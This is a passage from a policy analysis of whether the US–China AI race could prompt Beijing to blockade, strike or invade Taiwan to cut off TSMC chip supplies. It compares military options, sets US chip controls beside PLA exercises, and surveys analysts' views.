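Other assessments stress how dangerous an invasion would be for China. The Stimson Center (2025) gives four reasons, including the risk of nuclear escalation and the political gamble for the Communist Party. It also suspects that many people in the defence world treat an invasion as inevitable because they need a threat to justify their budgets. One of the officials who spoke to Reuters said a landing would probably be the hardest military operation since the Allied invasion of Normandy. According to Asia Times, US intelligence agencies reported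 in March 2026 that Chinese officials themselves see a landing as very risky.

China could try to shorten the war by killing Taiwan's leaders at the start and seizing the island before Washington reacted. In *The Short-War Illusion*, Curlee (2026) doubts this would work, given Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 and the American experience in Iran.

The disagreement between Shugart and Blair matters less for the race scenarios than it seems, because neither view implies that China could successfully invade within a few weeks of bad news about AI. If Shugart is right, China would have a plausible chance of victory after a large mobilisation, which would take longer. If Blair is right, even a few extra months wouldn't help.

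### Closing the island

The PLA can surround Taiwan at very short notice. In 2024 it practised a blockade in two large exercises, each held within days of a speech by President Lai. In another exercise in late December 2025, Chinese ships probably simulated a blockade of the northern port of Keelung and took up positions from which they could intercept traffic to Kaohsiung, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025*. Chinese aircraft flew 201 sorties. Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, found that the live fire came closer to Taiwan than in any earlier exercise.

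The exercise affected 11 of Taipei's 14 flight routes, but The EurAsian Times reported that no international flights were cancelled. AI chips usually travel by air because they are light and extremely valuable. To stop shipments quickly, China would have to close the airspace as well as the ports, and convince airlines that it might shoot at their planes.

A real blockade could begin as one of these exercises, perhaps within days of an order, but it would be harder to sustain. The Pentagon expects a blockade to last weeks or months and to come with missile strikes, cyberattacks and possibly the seizure of outlying islands. The Irish Times' *Taiwan prepares for war, but China has other options* (2026) raises the possibility of a "blockade by fire", which could cut off Taiwan's supplies with less disruption to other countries. Even if China did not stop the flights, the fabs would run short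 of power within weeks as Taiwan's gas ran out.

A quarantine would need even less preparation. The Institute for the Study of War reported in August 2026 that China's coast guard had kept up permanent patrols east of Taiwan since June. RANE's *Taiwan report highlights evolving security orientation* (2025) describes exercises in which Chinese crews practised identifying, inspecting and capturing ships. But a quarantine limited to shipping might barely affect the chip trade, which relies on air cargo. A coast guard cannot board aircraft in flight. Beijing could demand that cargo planes land in China for inspection, but it would need fighter jets to enforce the demand, which would look much less like law enforcement.

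China can also put pressure on the chip industry by delaying exports at customs. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Nikkei Asia reported in August that shipments of germanium and high-grade quartz to Taiwan were getting stuck at Chinese customs. The delays have set makers of chip equipment back by months. Beijing can do this without warships and can easily deny or reverse it, but it works slowly and has not stopped TSMC's production.

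### Striking the fabs or their power

Missiles would stop production fastest, and two of the PLA's known weaknesses would hardly matter against a fab. Jones and colleagues doubt that the PLA can find and hit unplanned targets quickly, but a fab doesn't move, so planners could choose the aim points years ahead. The Pentagon doubts that the PLA can assess damage fast enough to order a second strike, but a few hits on the clean rooms might make one unnecessary. The Rocket Force already prepares to attack Taiwan's air bases, radar sites and command centres, so it could probably add the fabs to its targets within days.

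Taiwan's missile defences would do little to change this. The island plans to deploy at least 128 new Chiang Kung interceptors in two batteries. If crews fired two at each incoming missile, those 128 could stop 64 at most. Older systems, including American Patriots, would help, but they would also have to protect the air bases and the government.

China could attack the electricity supply instead. RANE mentions a Taiwanese report of Chinese missile strikes on replicas of the island's natural gas storage. Destroying the real tanks would remove a gas reserve of about ten days and leave the island short of electricity. Fabs run around the clock, and even a short power cut can ruin the wafers. The fabs would survive, but chip production would be less certain to stop than after a direct hit, because Taiwan might restore some power by rationing or burning more coal.

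The practice strikes show that the PLA has considered attacking Taiwan's energy supply, but they are not evidence of an interest in American AI, since cutting off the gas is also an obvious way to make the island surrender. The Pentagon's list of likely targets for a missile campaign does not include chip factories.

### Taiwan's preparations for a siege

Taiwan is preparing for a longer fight. Its annual Han Kuang exercise has grown to ten days, with more than 22,000 reservists and simultaneous civil defence drills, according to The Cipher Brief's *As Taiwan launches military drills, a pressing question for Washington*. Lai wants to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP before 2030. The Strategist's *Xi's Taiwan scorecard* describes a US$40 billion defence plan, but also a legislature that has repeatedly blocked budgets. In May 2026 lawmakers removed funding for the Chiang Kung and other Taiwanese-made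 weapons. Ha (2026) reported in *China & Taiwan Update, September 11, 2026* that the cabinet then proposed a supplementary budget to speed up such projects.

Taiwan's defences still have wide gaps. A US congressional study found problems with military manpower, civil defence and the resilience of essential infrastructure, according to a summary in 自由時報, *美國國會報告揭台灣防衛5大挑戰 兵源、民防與軍費全被點名* (2026). Taiwan's government proposes to build about 200,000 drones over five years. Shugart calculates that Ukraine makes that many in roughly ten days, and Ukraine can import parts overland from friendly neighbours.

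More drones and trained reservists would slow an invasion and increase China's losses. Larger stocks of fuel and food would help the population hold out against a blockade. Neither would do much to protect the chip supply, because a besieged government would supply scarce electricity to hospitals and the armed forces before fabs whose chips could not leave the island.

### Stopping the chips or taking the island

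The table compares the four options. Only the preparation time for an invasion is based on a published calendar. The other times are rough inferences from how fast the PLA starts its exercises and how long Taiwan's fuel would last.

| Option | Preparation | Time until chip exports stop | Ease of reversal | Risk of war with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Four months to over a year, plus any wait for good weather | First day of fighting | Almost none | Very high |
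| Blockade | Days to weeks; longer to sustain it under attack | At once if China closes the airspace; otherwise weeks | Possible, but humiliating for Beijing | High |
| Quarantine | Days to weeks | Perhaps never, if planes keep flying | Easy | Lower, but it could escalate |
| Missile strikes on fabs or power | Days | Hours to days, apart from finished stock | Fabs: years to rebuild. Power: weeks or months to repair | High |

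Three of the four could happen within the months that the scenarios allow. The timing of the February 2027 troop movements in *AI 2027* is also realistic, because the PLA has repeatedly done something similar within days.

But the fast options are poor ways to gain Taiwan. Culver thought measures short of an invasion probably could not force the island to surrender, and Blair and Shugart, who disagree on much else, both think such pressure is unlikely to achieve Beijing's political aims. The Pentagon calls a landing the most decisive option and the riskiest. If China only wanted to slow American AI, it would not need Taiwan to surrender, and a few dozen missiles might be enough.

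But firing them would make a later invasion harder. Taiwan would mobilise, the United States could send forces to the region, and both would have months to prepare while China was still gathering ferries for the crossing. If China wanted to take the island as well as cut off American chip supplies, it would do better to leave the fabs alone until its army was ready to sail. The timing of the cutoff would then depend on China's military preparations, however urgent the AI race had become.

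A longer race would give China more time to act. If Beijing expected superintelligence in the mid-2030s, it could spend a year or two preparing an invasion and still cut off Taiwan's chips early enough to affect the race. By then, however, TSMC should be making many more chips in Arizona.

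## What Beijing's conduct and statements show

China could disrupt Taiwan's chip supply at short notice, but its stated reasons and past behaviour are better evidence of whether it would do so because of AI. Beijing's published grounds for using force against Taiwan concern the island's political status. Its responses to a series of American chip controls since 2020 show how it reacts when Washington widens its lead in computing power.

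### The stated grounds for force

China put its grounds for using force into law in March 2005, after Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, declared that there was one country on each side of the strait. Article 8 of the National People's Congress's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) allows "non-peaceful means" in three cases: if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if a major incident occurs that would lead to secession, or if peaceful unification has become impossible. The Chinese word is closer to "may" than to the English translation's "shall", which would make force an obligation. The cabinet and the Central Military Commission make the decision and promptly report it to the legislature.

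China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law doesn't mention chips or AI. Article 3 describes the dispute as a legacy of the Chinese civil war. Article 9 requires the state to do its utmost to protect the property of civilians and foreigners in Taiwan. Bombing TSMC, which has many American shareholders, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The third ground is vague enough to cover an attack motivated by AI. Beijing alone judges when peaceful unification has become impossible, and its leaders could decide that it had if they expected an American superintelligence to protect Taiwan permanently. AI would then add to an old motive, and the law would not need to change. The law would not prevent an attack for some other reason either, since no Chinese court would enforce it against the leadership.

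Later official statements keep to the same subject. In an August 2022 white paper, the government called force a last resort against separatists or "external forces" that crossed China's red lines. Xi Jinping repeated the threat against both groups at the Communist Party's congress that October, nine days after Washington announced sweeping controls on AI chips. He did not cite the controls as a reason for using force, though his staff had probably been drafting the speech for months. In another major speech on Taiwan on 12 November 2026, Xi urged peaceful unification and did not mention force, according to *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

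### What the 2027 goal means

The PLA turns 100 in August 2027, and in October 2020 the Communist Party made that anniversary the deadline for a stage of military modernisation. The published goal does not mention Taiwan, but American officials have connected the two. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Pacific, warned that China might move against the island within six years, a period often called the "Davidson window". In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully. Burns added that Xi had not necessarily decided to attack, but many people took the order as a plan to invade.

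Reading 2027 as the date of a planned invasion confuses capability with intent, as Bryce Barros, an analyst at a Taiwanese defence research institute, told TaiwanPlus in *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027*. The Chinese Communist Party chose the date two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI does not explain it.

The Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military, from December 2025, deals mainly with capability. According to Defense News (2026), the Pentagon believes China is preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 and is refining its options, including "brute force". US intelligence agencies addressed intent in their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, judging that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027, have no fixed timetable for unification and would prefer to achieve it without force.

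The agencies also said China might use force to compel unification or to counter what Beijing sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise. The second reason is the closest that any of these official judgements comes to the AI motive. China's leaders could see such an attempt if Taiwan's factories supplied American AI companies while US rules kept the same chips from Chinese ones. But the published passages do not make that connection, and their wording also covers arms sales and military cooperation.

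The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the public version of the US intelligence assessment does not explain its reasoning and that it appeared as Donald Trump was taking a friendlier tone towards China. Some China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the assessment's judgements about Taiwan were faulty. AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responding that Taiwan was China's internal affair.

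If the agencies are right, the hawks in *AI 2027* would have a harder task than the story suggests, because they would have to persuade China's leaders to go to war, not just to change the date of an invasion already planned for late 2027.

### Chip controls and exercises side by side

If China used military pressure on Taiwan to respond to chip controls, large exercises should tend to follow new controls. An article in Domino Theory, an online magazine, counts seven major exercises around Taiwan since August 2022. The table also includes two large deployments that Beijing did not announce, in December 2024 and November 2026.

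| Date | Main US chip measures | Large PLA exercises, with Beijing's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2020 | Foreign fabs that use American tools need permission to make Huawei's chips; SMIC joins a trade blacklist | |
| 4–10 August 2022 | | Drills simulating a blockade: a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House |
| 7 October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
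| 8–10 April 2023 | | Joint Sword: President Tsai Ing-wen's meeting with Pelosi's successor in California |
| 19 August 2023 | | Air and sea drills: Lai Ching-te's stopovers in the United States as vice president |
| 17 October 2023 | Wider controls, covering chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits | |
| 23–24 May 2024 | | Joint Sword-2024A: "punishment" for separatism after Lai's inauguration |
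| 14 October 2024 | | Joint Sword-2024B: a warning to separatists after Lai's National Day speech |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 more companies on the blacklist | |
| About 9–12 December 2024 | | Large naval deployment after Lai's stopovers in Hawaii and Guam: no reason given |
| 13 January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, withdrawn in May | |
| 1–2 April 2025 | | Strait Thunder-2025A: a warning to separatists, after Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" |
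| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China; Washington relents in July | |
| 29 September 2025 | Blacklist extends to subsidiaries; suspended in November | |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Looser rules: Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | |
| 29–30 December 2025 | | Justice Mission 2025: a warning to separatists and "external interference", after a record US arms package |
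| Early November 2026 | | Unannounced drills with more than 100 vessels: Beijing calls its carrier's activity "routine" |
| 16 November 2026 | New limits on renting chips abroad and on exports to five countries | |

Beijing's announced exercises have tended to follow political events more closely than US chip controls. Five of the seven began within a week of a visit, speech or meeting that Beijing had complained about. The first large exercise after the October 2022 controls came six months later, and the first after the October 2023 controls came seven months later. The Justice Mission exercise came three weeks after Trump had loosened the controls, so it could hardly have been a protest against a tighter chip policy.

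The one close match between a new control and an exercise came in December 2024, when Chinese ships massed about a week after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. Lai had also just returned from stopovers on American soil, and similar stopovers had set off drills in 2023. Nine exercises in 52 months give roughly a 16% chance that one will begin in the 30 days after any given date. The table lists seven new controls since the first exercise, so about one should have preceded an exercise by 30 days or less by chance alone.

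This is a small sample, and other ways of choosing the events could yield more matches. For example, Washington blacklisted several Chinese computing companies a week before Strait Thunder, but such smaller measures are so frequent that a few will fall shortly before any exercise. A Chinese military drone also flew through the airspace of Pratas, a remote Taiwanese island, two days after Washington and Taipei agreed on a large chip investment deal in January 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that this was possibly the first confirmed PLA violation of Taiwan's airspace in decades. Analysts thought China was testing Taiwan's rules for opening fire.

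The timing of an exercise is also imperfect evidence of its purpose. The PLA plans large exercises well ahead, so Beijing may wait for a suitable provocation and then present the exercise as a response. An unstated worry about AI could therefore have affected how many exercises China holds but not when it holds them. If so, military pressure should have grown as the controls tightened and AI improved, but the figures are mixed. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in November 2026, the most of any month that year but well below the 402 of November 2025 and the 420 of November 2024. Chinese naval activity reached its highest level of the year. The purge of senior officers may have reduced the number of flights, so even a clear fall would not prove that Beijing was unconcerned about AI.

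### The drills of November 2026

The most recent large drills show how hard it is to infer a motive from the movements of ships and aircraft. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the drills were larger than Justice Mission and included simulated attacks on cities. Ships from three of China's regional commands took part, and a submarine fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland. The official called it "silent intimidation" ahead of the month's international meetings. Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, also treat the activity as one of the PLA's largest exercises in the region. But Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks it was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise.

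Nobody in these accounts mentions chips as a reason. The drills also peaked on 2 November, when Taiwan counted 49 aircraft, the highest daily total of 2026. Washington issued the new chip rule two weeks later, on 16 November. From 14 to 20 November, Connell finds an average of only four aircraft a day. China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that week, which would explain the calm. There were no flights on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. The activity seems to follow the diplomatic and electoral calendar much more closely than American chip policy.

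### How Beijing has answered chip controls

Beijing has responded to US chip export controls many times, usually with trade measures and often within days. It challenged the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization that December. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. Two months later, after the Netherlands also restricted exports of chipmaking machines, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in military electronics. It announced a similar licence requirement for graphite three days after the US controls of October 2023.

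In the clearest exchange, in December 2024, China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths. Each side then suspended its measures as part of a trade truce. Unlike military exercises around Taiwan, these export controls directly hurt American industry and give Beijing something it can ease in return for a concession.

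China has also turned away American chips. According to Domino Theory, three Chinese agencies pressed companies from July 2025 not to buy Nvidia's H20. In November, Beijing banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres and stopped ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from buying Nvidia's. According to the article, Beijing accepted a short-term shortage to gain leverage. Washington did soon approve sales of the stronger H200 to China. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that the offer might be a trick to make China relax its efforts to produce its own chips.

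Beijing has also put quiet economic pressure on Taiwan's chip industry, most clearly through the slow customs clearance of germanium and quartz in August 2026. The Institute for the Study of War reports that officials questioned Chinese suppliers about their customers, and that China controls about 60% of the world's germanium. Beijing gave no public explanation, so the delays could have been a response to chip policy, Taiwan's politics or both.

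Beijing responded with restraint to the US rule of 16 November 2026. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify who uses their chips. Exporters also need extra licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule threatens the rented and smuggled computing power on which Chinese AI companies depend. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

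A week later Beijing eased the pressure. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China extended its pause of the December 2024 mineral ban until 27 January 2027. A Chinese trade expert quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of goodwill. The extension lasts only two months, so Beijing could soon bring the ban back, and a separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force throughout.

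### The argument for a feedback loop

The article in Domino Theory reaches the more worrying conclusion that the AI race and the military pressure on Taiwan have reinforced each other since 2022. Each government sees an attack in what the other considers self-defense. China's threats encourage the United States to protect its lead and move chip production home. Tighter controls and new American factories then leave China further behind and make Taiwan less valuable to Washington, which gives Beijing more reason to apply pressure before its opportunity passes.

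The American half of this argument is more convincing, since fear of losing Taiwan's fabs is one of Washington's stated reasons for subsidising new ones. But the events of 2022 illustrate it poorly. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which paid for many of those subsidies, before Pelosi reached Taipei, although Joe Biden signed it during the August exercises. The article acknowledges that the year's events did not necessarily cause one another.

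Its evidence for the Chinese half is weaker. It lists arms sales and Taiwanese politics as the drivers of Chinese pressure, then notes that every exercise surrounds the same fabs. Any exercise around Taiwan would surround them, whatever its purpose, because the fabs are on the island, and an exercise in the 1990s would have surrounded TSMC as well.

A post by a Chinese embassy is more suggestive. The day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, the embassy wrote on X that a Chinese satellite system was watching Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight fabs. The warning was addressed to separatists, but according to the article, it also carried a message about what might happen if the export controls continued. That reading is reasonable, since the embassy could have chosen a military base. But threatening the chip industry is also a good way to frighten Taiwanese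 voters, who know how much their economy depends on it.

The feedback loop could still develop. China's compute shortage has become more visible since 2025, and the article's argument is partly about incentives that will grow over time. So far, Beijing has mostly responded to the controls by restricting mineral exports and building its own chip industry, and both would make sense even if Taiwan had no fabs.

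### Chinese voices on seizing TSMC

The best-known Chinese call to seize TSMC came from Chen Wenling in May 2022. She was then chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, an influential think tank under the country's main economic planning agency. In a speech at a forum in Beijing, she said that China must take Taiwan, and in particular seize TSMC, if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She was also worried that the company was moving production to the United States.

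Chen's position gave her access to officials but no authority over military policy. Her speech was a public recommendation, and nothing since then indicates that the government adopted it. It also had little to do with the AI race. She spoke six months before ChatGPT appeared and five months before the main controls on AI chips, and she was worried about broad economic sanctions rather than a shortage of AI chips. She wanted China to have TSMC's factories, whereas the hawks in *AI 2027* mainly want to keep the factories' output from the Americans.

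The speech does show that a well-placed Chinese economist could publicly recommend seizing TSMC without disowning the idea afterwards. If she was willing to say so openly in 2022, others may have said it privately. But Western writers have cited this one speech for more than four years, which suggests that such statements by people of similar standing are rare.

China's government usually makes a different complaint about TSMC. Spokespeople for its Taiwan Affairs Office accuse Taiwan's ruling party of giving the company away to the United States. The accusation presents the fabs as a Taiwanese asset that Taipei is failing to protect, and is meant to turn Taiwanese voters against their government. China's leaders could also use it to justify acting before more of TSMC leaves Taiwan, though they have not done so.

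### Whether China's leaders expect superintelligence

An attack to stop an American superintelligence would make sense only to leaders who believed the United States would soon build one. No public evidence shows that Xi or his closest colleagues believe this. Chinese policy documents treat AI as extremely important, but mainly as a source of economic growth and military strength.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. Two years later, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and stressed practical applications and self-reliance in chips and software. The government's 2025 "AI+" plan promotes AI in manufacturing, robotics and other industries. Domino Theory suggests that planners may care less about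 building the most intelligent system than about using good ones widely.

China's armed forces also write about AI mainly as a way to fight better. In August 2026 the PLA's newspaper predicted that AI would transform long-range strikes and reconnaissance and make drone swarms far more effective. The Institute for the Study of War describes the PLA's idea of "dissipative warfare", in which an army uses better information to stop its enemy from fighting as a coherent whole. Officers who expect this could worry about falling behind the United States, but their worry would be about a gradual change in the military balance, with no single moment after which it was too late to act.

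The American title of November's chip rule refers to "super intelligence technology", which makes Beijing's reaction revealing. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman complains that Washington is interfering with trade and suppressing China's high-tech industries. China objects to controls on ordinary technology in much the same way. However, a government that feared superintelligence might prefer not to say so, especially if it was trying to get the rule withdrawn.

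China's chip purchases may be better evidence, because turning down chips means giving up computing power. In 2025 its leaders discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. If they had expected superintelligence by 2027, they would have had strong reasons to let companies buy every chip they could get. Their choice is consistent with expecting a long competition and wanting China's own industry to be ready for it. It does not rule out a belief in eventual superintelligence, and Beijing's position has since softened. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of its H200 and related products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

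China's leaders have certainly heard the idea of AGI. DeepSeek's founder, who says his company is trying to build it, attended a meeting with Xi in February 2025, and Alibaba's chief executive said later that year that his company's goal was superintelligence. The leaders' views could therefore change quickly, perhaps after a single demonstration or a briefing from someone they trust.

In the earlier model of the decision, *b* is the leadership's belief that AI will be decisive. Lowering *b* from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the AI term from 6 to 1. With the cost of war at 40, AI would then tip the decision only if Beijing's existing motives were worth between 39 and 40. The public evidence fits a low value of *b* better than a high one, but it is not enough to estimate the value.

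### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the dispute over chips became more prominent during the year. The war with Iran delayed their first meeting, in Beijing. The second, in Washington on 24 September, started an AI dialogue between the two governments but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The two leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, which *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) describes as a way of postponing the hard questions, including rare earths and technology restrictions.

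The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was a harder test. Washington had issued its new chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. His successor then announced, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) reported that Trump's cabinet was divided over how to handle advanced chips reaching China.

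Xi responded by being unusually friendly. He met Trump at the airport, breaking almost fifty years of precedent, and said the two countries should manage disagreements to keep conflicts from escalating. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) cites the Chinese account of the talks, in which both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration and saw Trump himself as its best hope of stopping them. This approach had worked before, when Trump agreed to H200 sales after meeting Xi in 2025.

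At least while Trump is willing to bargain, Beijing can therefore seek chips through negotiation, which would harm it far less than a war. The summits may also have reduced friction over Taiwan. Connell notes that Washington announced no arms sales to the island in November and that no allied warship sailed through the strait.

The opportunity may not last. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and the pause in the mineral ban on 27 January. If both lapsed, Beijing would be free to resume its most damaging trade measures. Whether it did so or put pressure on Taiwan instead would be informative.

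### How far past restraint can be trusted

If none of the seven new controls since August 2022 led to a military response from Beijing, the chance that another control of the same kind will is probably low. But seven cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. Even if China had a 35% chance of responding militarily to each control, there would be about a one in twenty chance that it responded to none of the seven.

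The stakes have also changed. The PLA held the first of these exercises before ChatGPT existed, when a shortage of AI chips looked like a problem for a few technology companies. The title of Washington's October 2022 rule referred to supercomputers, while the November 2026 rule refers to superintelligence. By 5 December, Chinese leaders had had less than three weeks to respond to the new rule. Their patience when AI was a promising product is weaker evidence of what they would do if they came to see it as a threat to their hold on power.

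Chinese leaders' private discussions are the largest gap in the evidence. A decision on Taiwan would involve very few people, and the most important arguments might never reach the ministries that issue public statements. Friendly diplomacy would not prove peaceful intentions. Japan's leaders agreed at a secret conference in September 1941 to prepare for war with the United States, and their diplomats kept negotiating in Washington until the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

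## What analysts and forecasters judge

Outsiders cannot observe how China's leaders would decide whether to attack Taiwan, so analysts infer Beijing's reasons from its interests and history. Few analysts have examined AI as a reason, and most of those few think that it would add to older motives or that it matters more to Washington than to Beijing. Forecasters estimate the probability of a war but rarely ask what would cause it.

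### A window that could close

Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make the fullest case for AI as a motive. They think Beijing may want to cut off Taiwan's chips before American dependence on them shrinks. They consider it debatable whether Xi expects AGI soon, but think faster progress in American labs, continued chip controls and alarming talk in Washington and Silicon Valley could convince him. Some of that talk has since appeared in official documents, such as the title of November's chip rule.

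Analysts and forecasters also worry about the political calendar. The Communist Party's congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. But these dates would matter even without AI, and the congress could just as well make Xi cautious, since he would have a lot to lose from a failed war just before it.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also describe Chinese research into "brain-inspired" systems and other alternatives to large language models. If Beijing expects one of these to succeed, it may worry less about the American lead in chips.

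At a hearing on 17 September 2025, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a US House subcommittee that current trends pointed to human-level AI by 2029. According to Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan*, he also said that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression", because Beijing would cut off the supply of advanced chips. He did not say that AI would start a crisis over Taiwan.

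Defense One's reporter went further, arguing that if Beijing expects AGI within four years, its harassment of Taiwan looks more menacing, and it might accept a depression in return for a lasting advantage in AI. This argument comes closer than anything else here to the claim that AI would cause the crisis, but the article's only evidence that Beijing expects AGI so soon is that Chinese state media increasingly repeat the 2029 prediction. Bloomberg Economics also estimated that a war would shrink China's economy more than America's, so China would not obviously come out ahead.

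Hammond also fears that the United States will build AGI but China will get most of the growth by using it in factories. He argues that the American economy has shifted towards services such as law and finance, which AI will make cheap. If the Chinese government also expected China to gain most, it would have little reason to start a war to stop American research.

Hammond wanted more subsidies for American chip plants, which would reduce what China could gain by cutting off Taiwan. He also supported the GAIN Act, a bill to make chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. The act would leave Chinese companies with fewer foreign chips, so China would also have less to lose by cutting off Taiwan.

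### A larger stake for Washington

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that the race has changed the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders made Taiwan part of their plan for national "rejuvenation" long before large language models attracted attention, and they would want it regardless of its economic value. Hsiao also reports that Chinese regulators are considering barring Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's. They would be unlikely to consider this if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its chip factories.

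This is good evidence against a plan to seize the fabs, but much weaker evidence against a plan to deny them to the United States, because China would lose less by destroying TSMC if it no longer needed the company.

American companies are becoming more dependent on Taiwan. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners there, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that American plants will make much difference before the race reaches a decisive stage, because AI is advancing quickly while shortages of labour and water slow construction.

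Other writers agree that the American stake in Taiwan is growing but differ on what to do about it. *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), a Wall Street Journal opinion article published the week of Trump's May summit with Xi, warned Trump not to treat the island as one more item to bargain over. It argued that a country set on winning the AI race cannot let its main rival control the industry that AI depends on.

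Lyle Goldstein, who studies the Chinese military, sees the US stake in Taiwan's chip industry as a danger. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he welcomes TSMC's plan to spend about $250 billion on American plants but fears that it will come to look like a bribe for defending Taiwan. He argues that protecting TSMC's factories on the island does not justify fighting a nuclear-armed China close to its own shores.

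Representative Seth Moulton expected the opposite, that American plants would make the United States less willing to fight. Goldstein may be right for the next few years, and Moulton later. As long as the Arizona plants need packaging and engineers from Taiwan, they give Americans another investment to protect without ending US dependence on the island.

A larger American stake could also prevent a war. In the earlier model, suppose Beijing's losses from a war would be 20 if the United States stayed out and 60 if it fought. With a 50% chance of American intervention, the expected loss is 40. If AI raises that chance to 70%, the expected loss rises to 48. The increase of 8 is more than the 6 that AI added to Beijing's motive, so in this example the race makes an attack less likely on balance. Any war that did break out would be more likely to involve the United States. The Lowy Institute has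 published a similar argument that coercing Taiwan would be riskier if the island became indispensable to AI as well as to chipmaking, because its friends would have more reason to help.

### Analysts who leave AI out

Specialists on China's politics and armed forces often explain the risk of conflict over Taiwan, or argue that it is low, without mentioning AI. Urmas Hõbepappel, writing for the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), considers an attack on the island unlikely while only two men run the Central Military Commission. One of them, Xi, also has to manage the party and the economy, and the other leads the anti-corruption agency. The PLA has yet to adopt the joint training that a blockade or invasion would need.

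Hõbepappel also raises the more worrying possibility that Xi removed China's top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack was infeasible and preferred 2035 to 2027 as the target year. Even if so, the two men disagreed about how soon the PLA could be ready, not about AI.

The Taipei Times reports that Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the chip industry, told a forum in June 2026 that journalists who call Taiwan the most dangerous place on Earth get the causality wrong, because the danger comes from China. David Feith, a former US official, said at the same forum that people discuss the security of chip supplies only because Xi and the Communist Party want to annex the island. Both were discussing who is to blame, so their remarks leave open whether AI could affect the timing of a conflict.

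Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that talk of a 2027 countdown exaggerates the risk and causes needless panic. Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026) reports that Senator Tammy Duckworth is more concerned about a blockade that China would present as a maritime safety measure.

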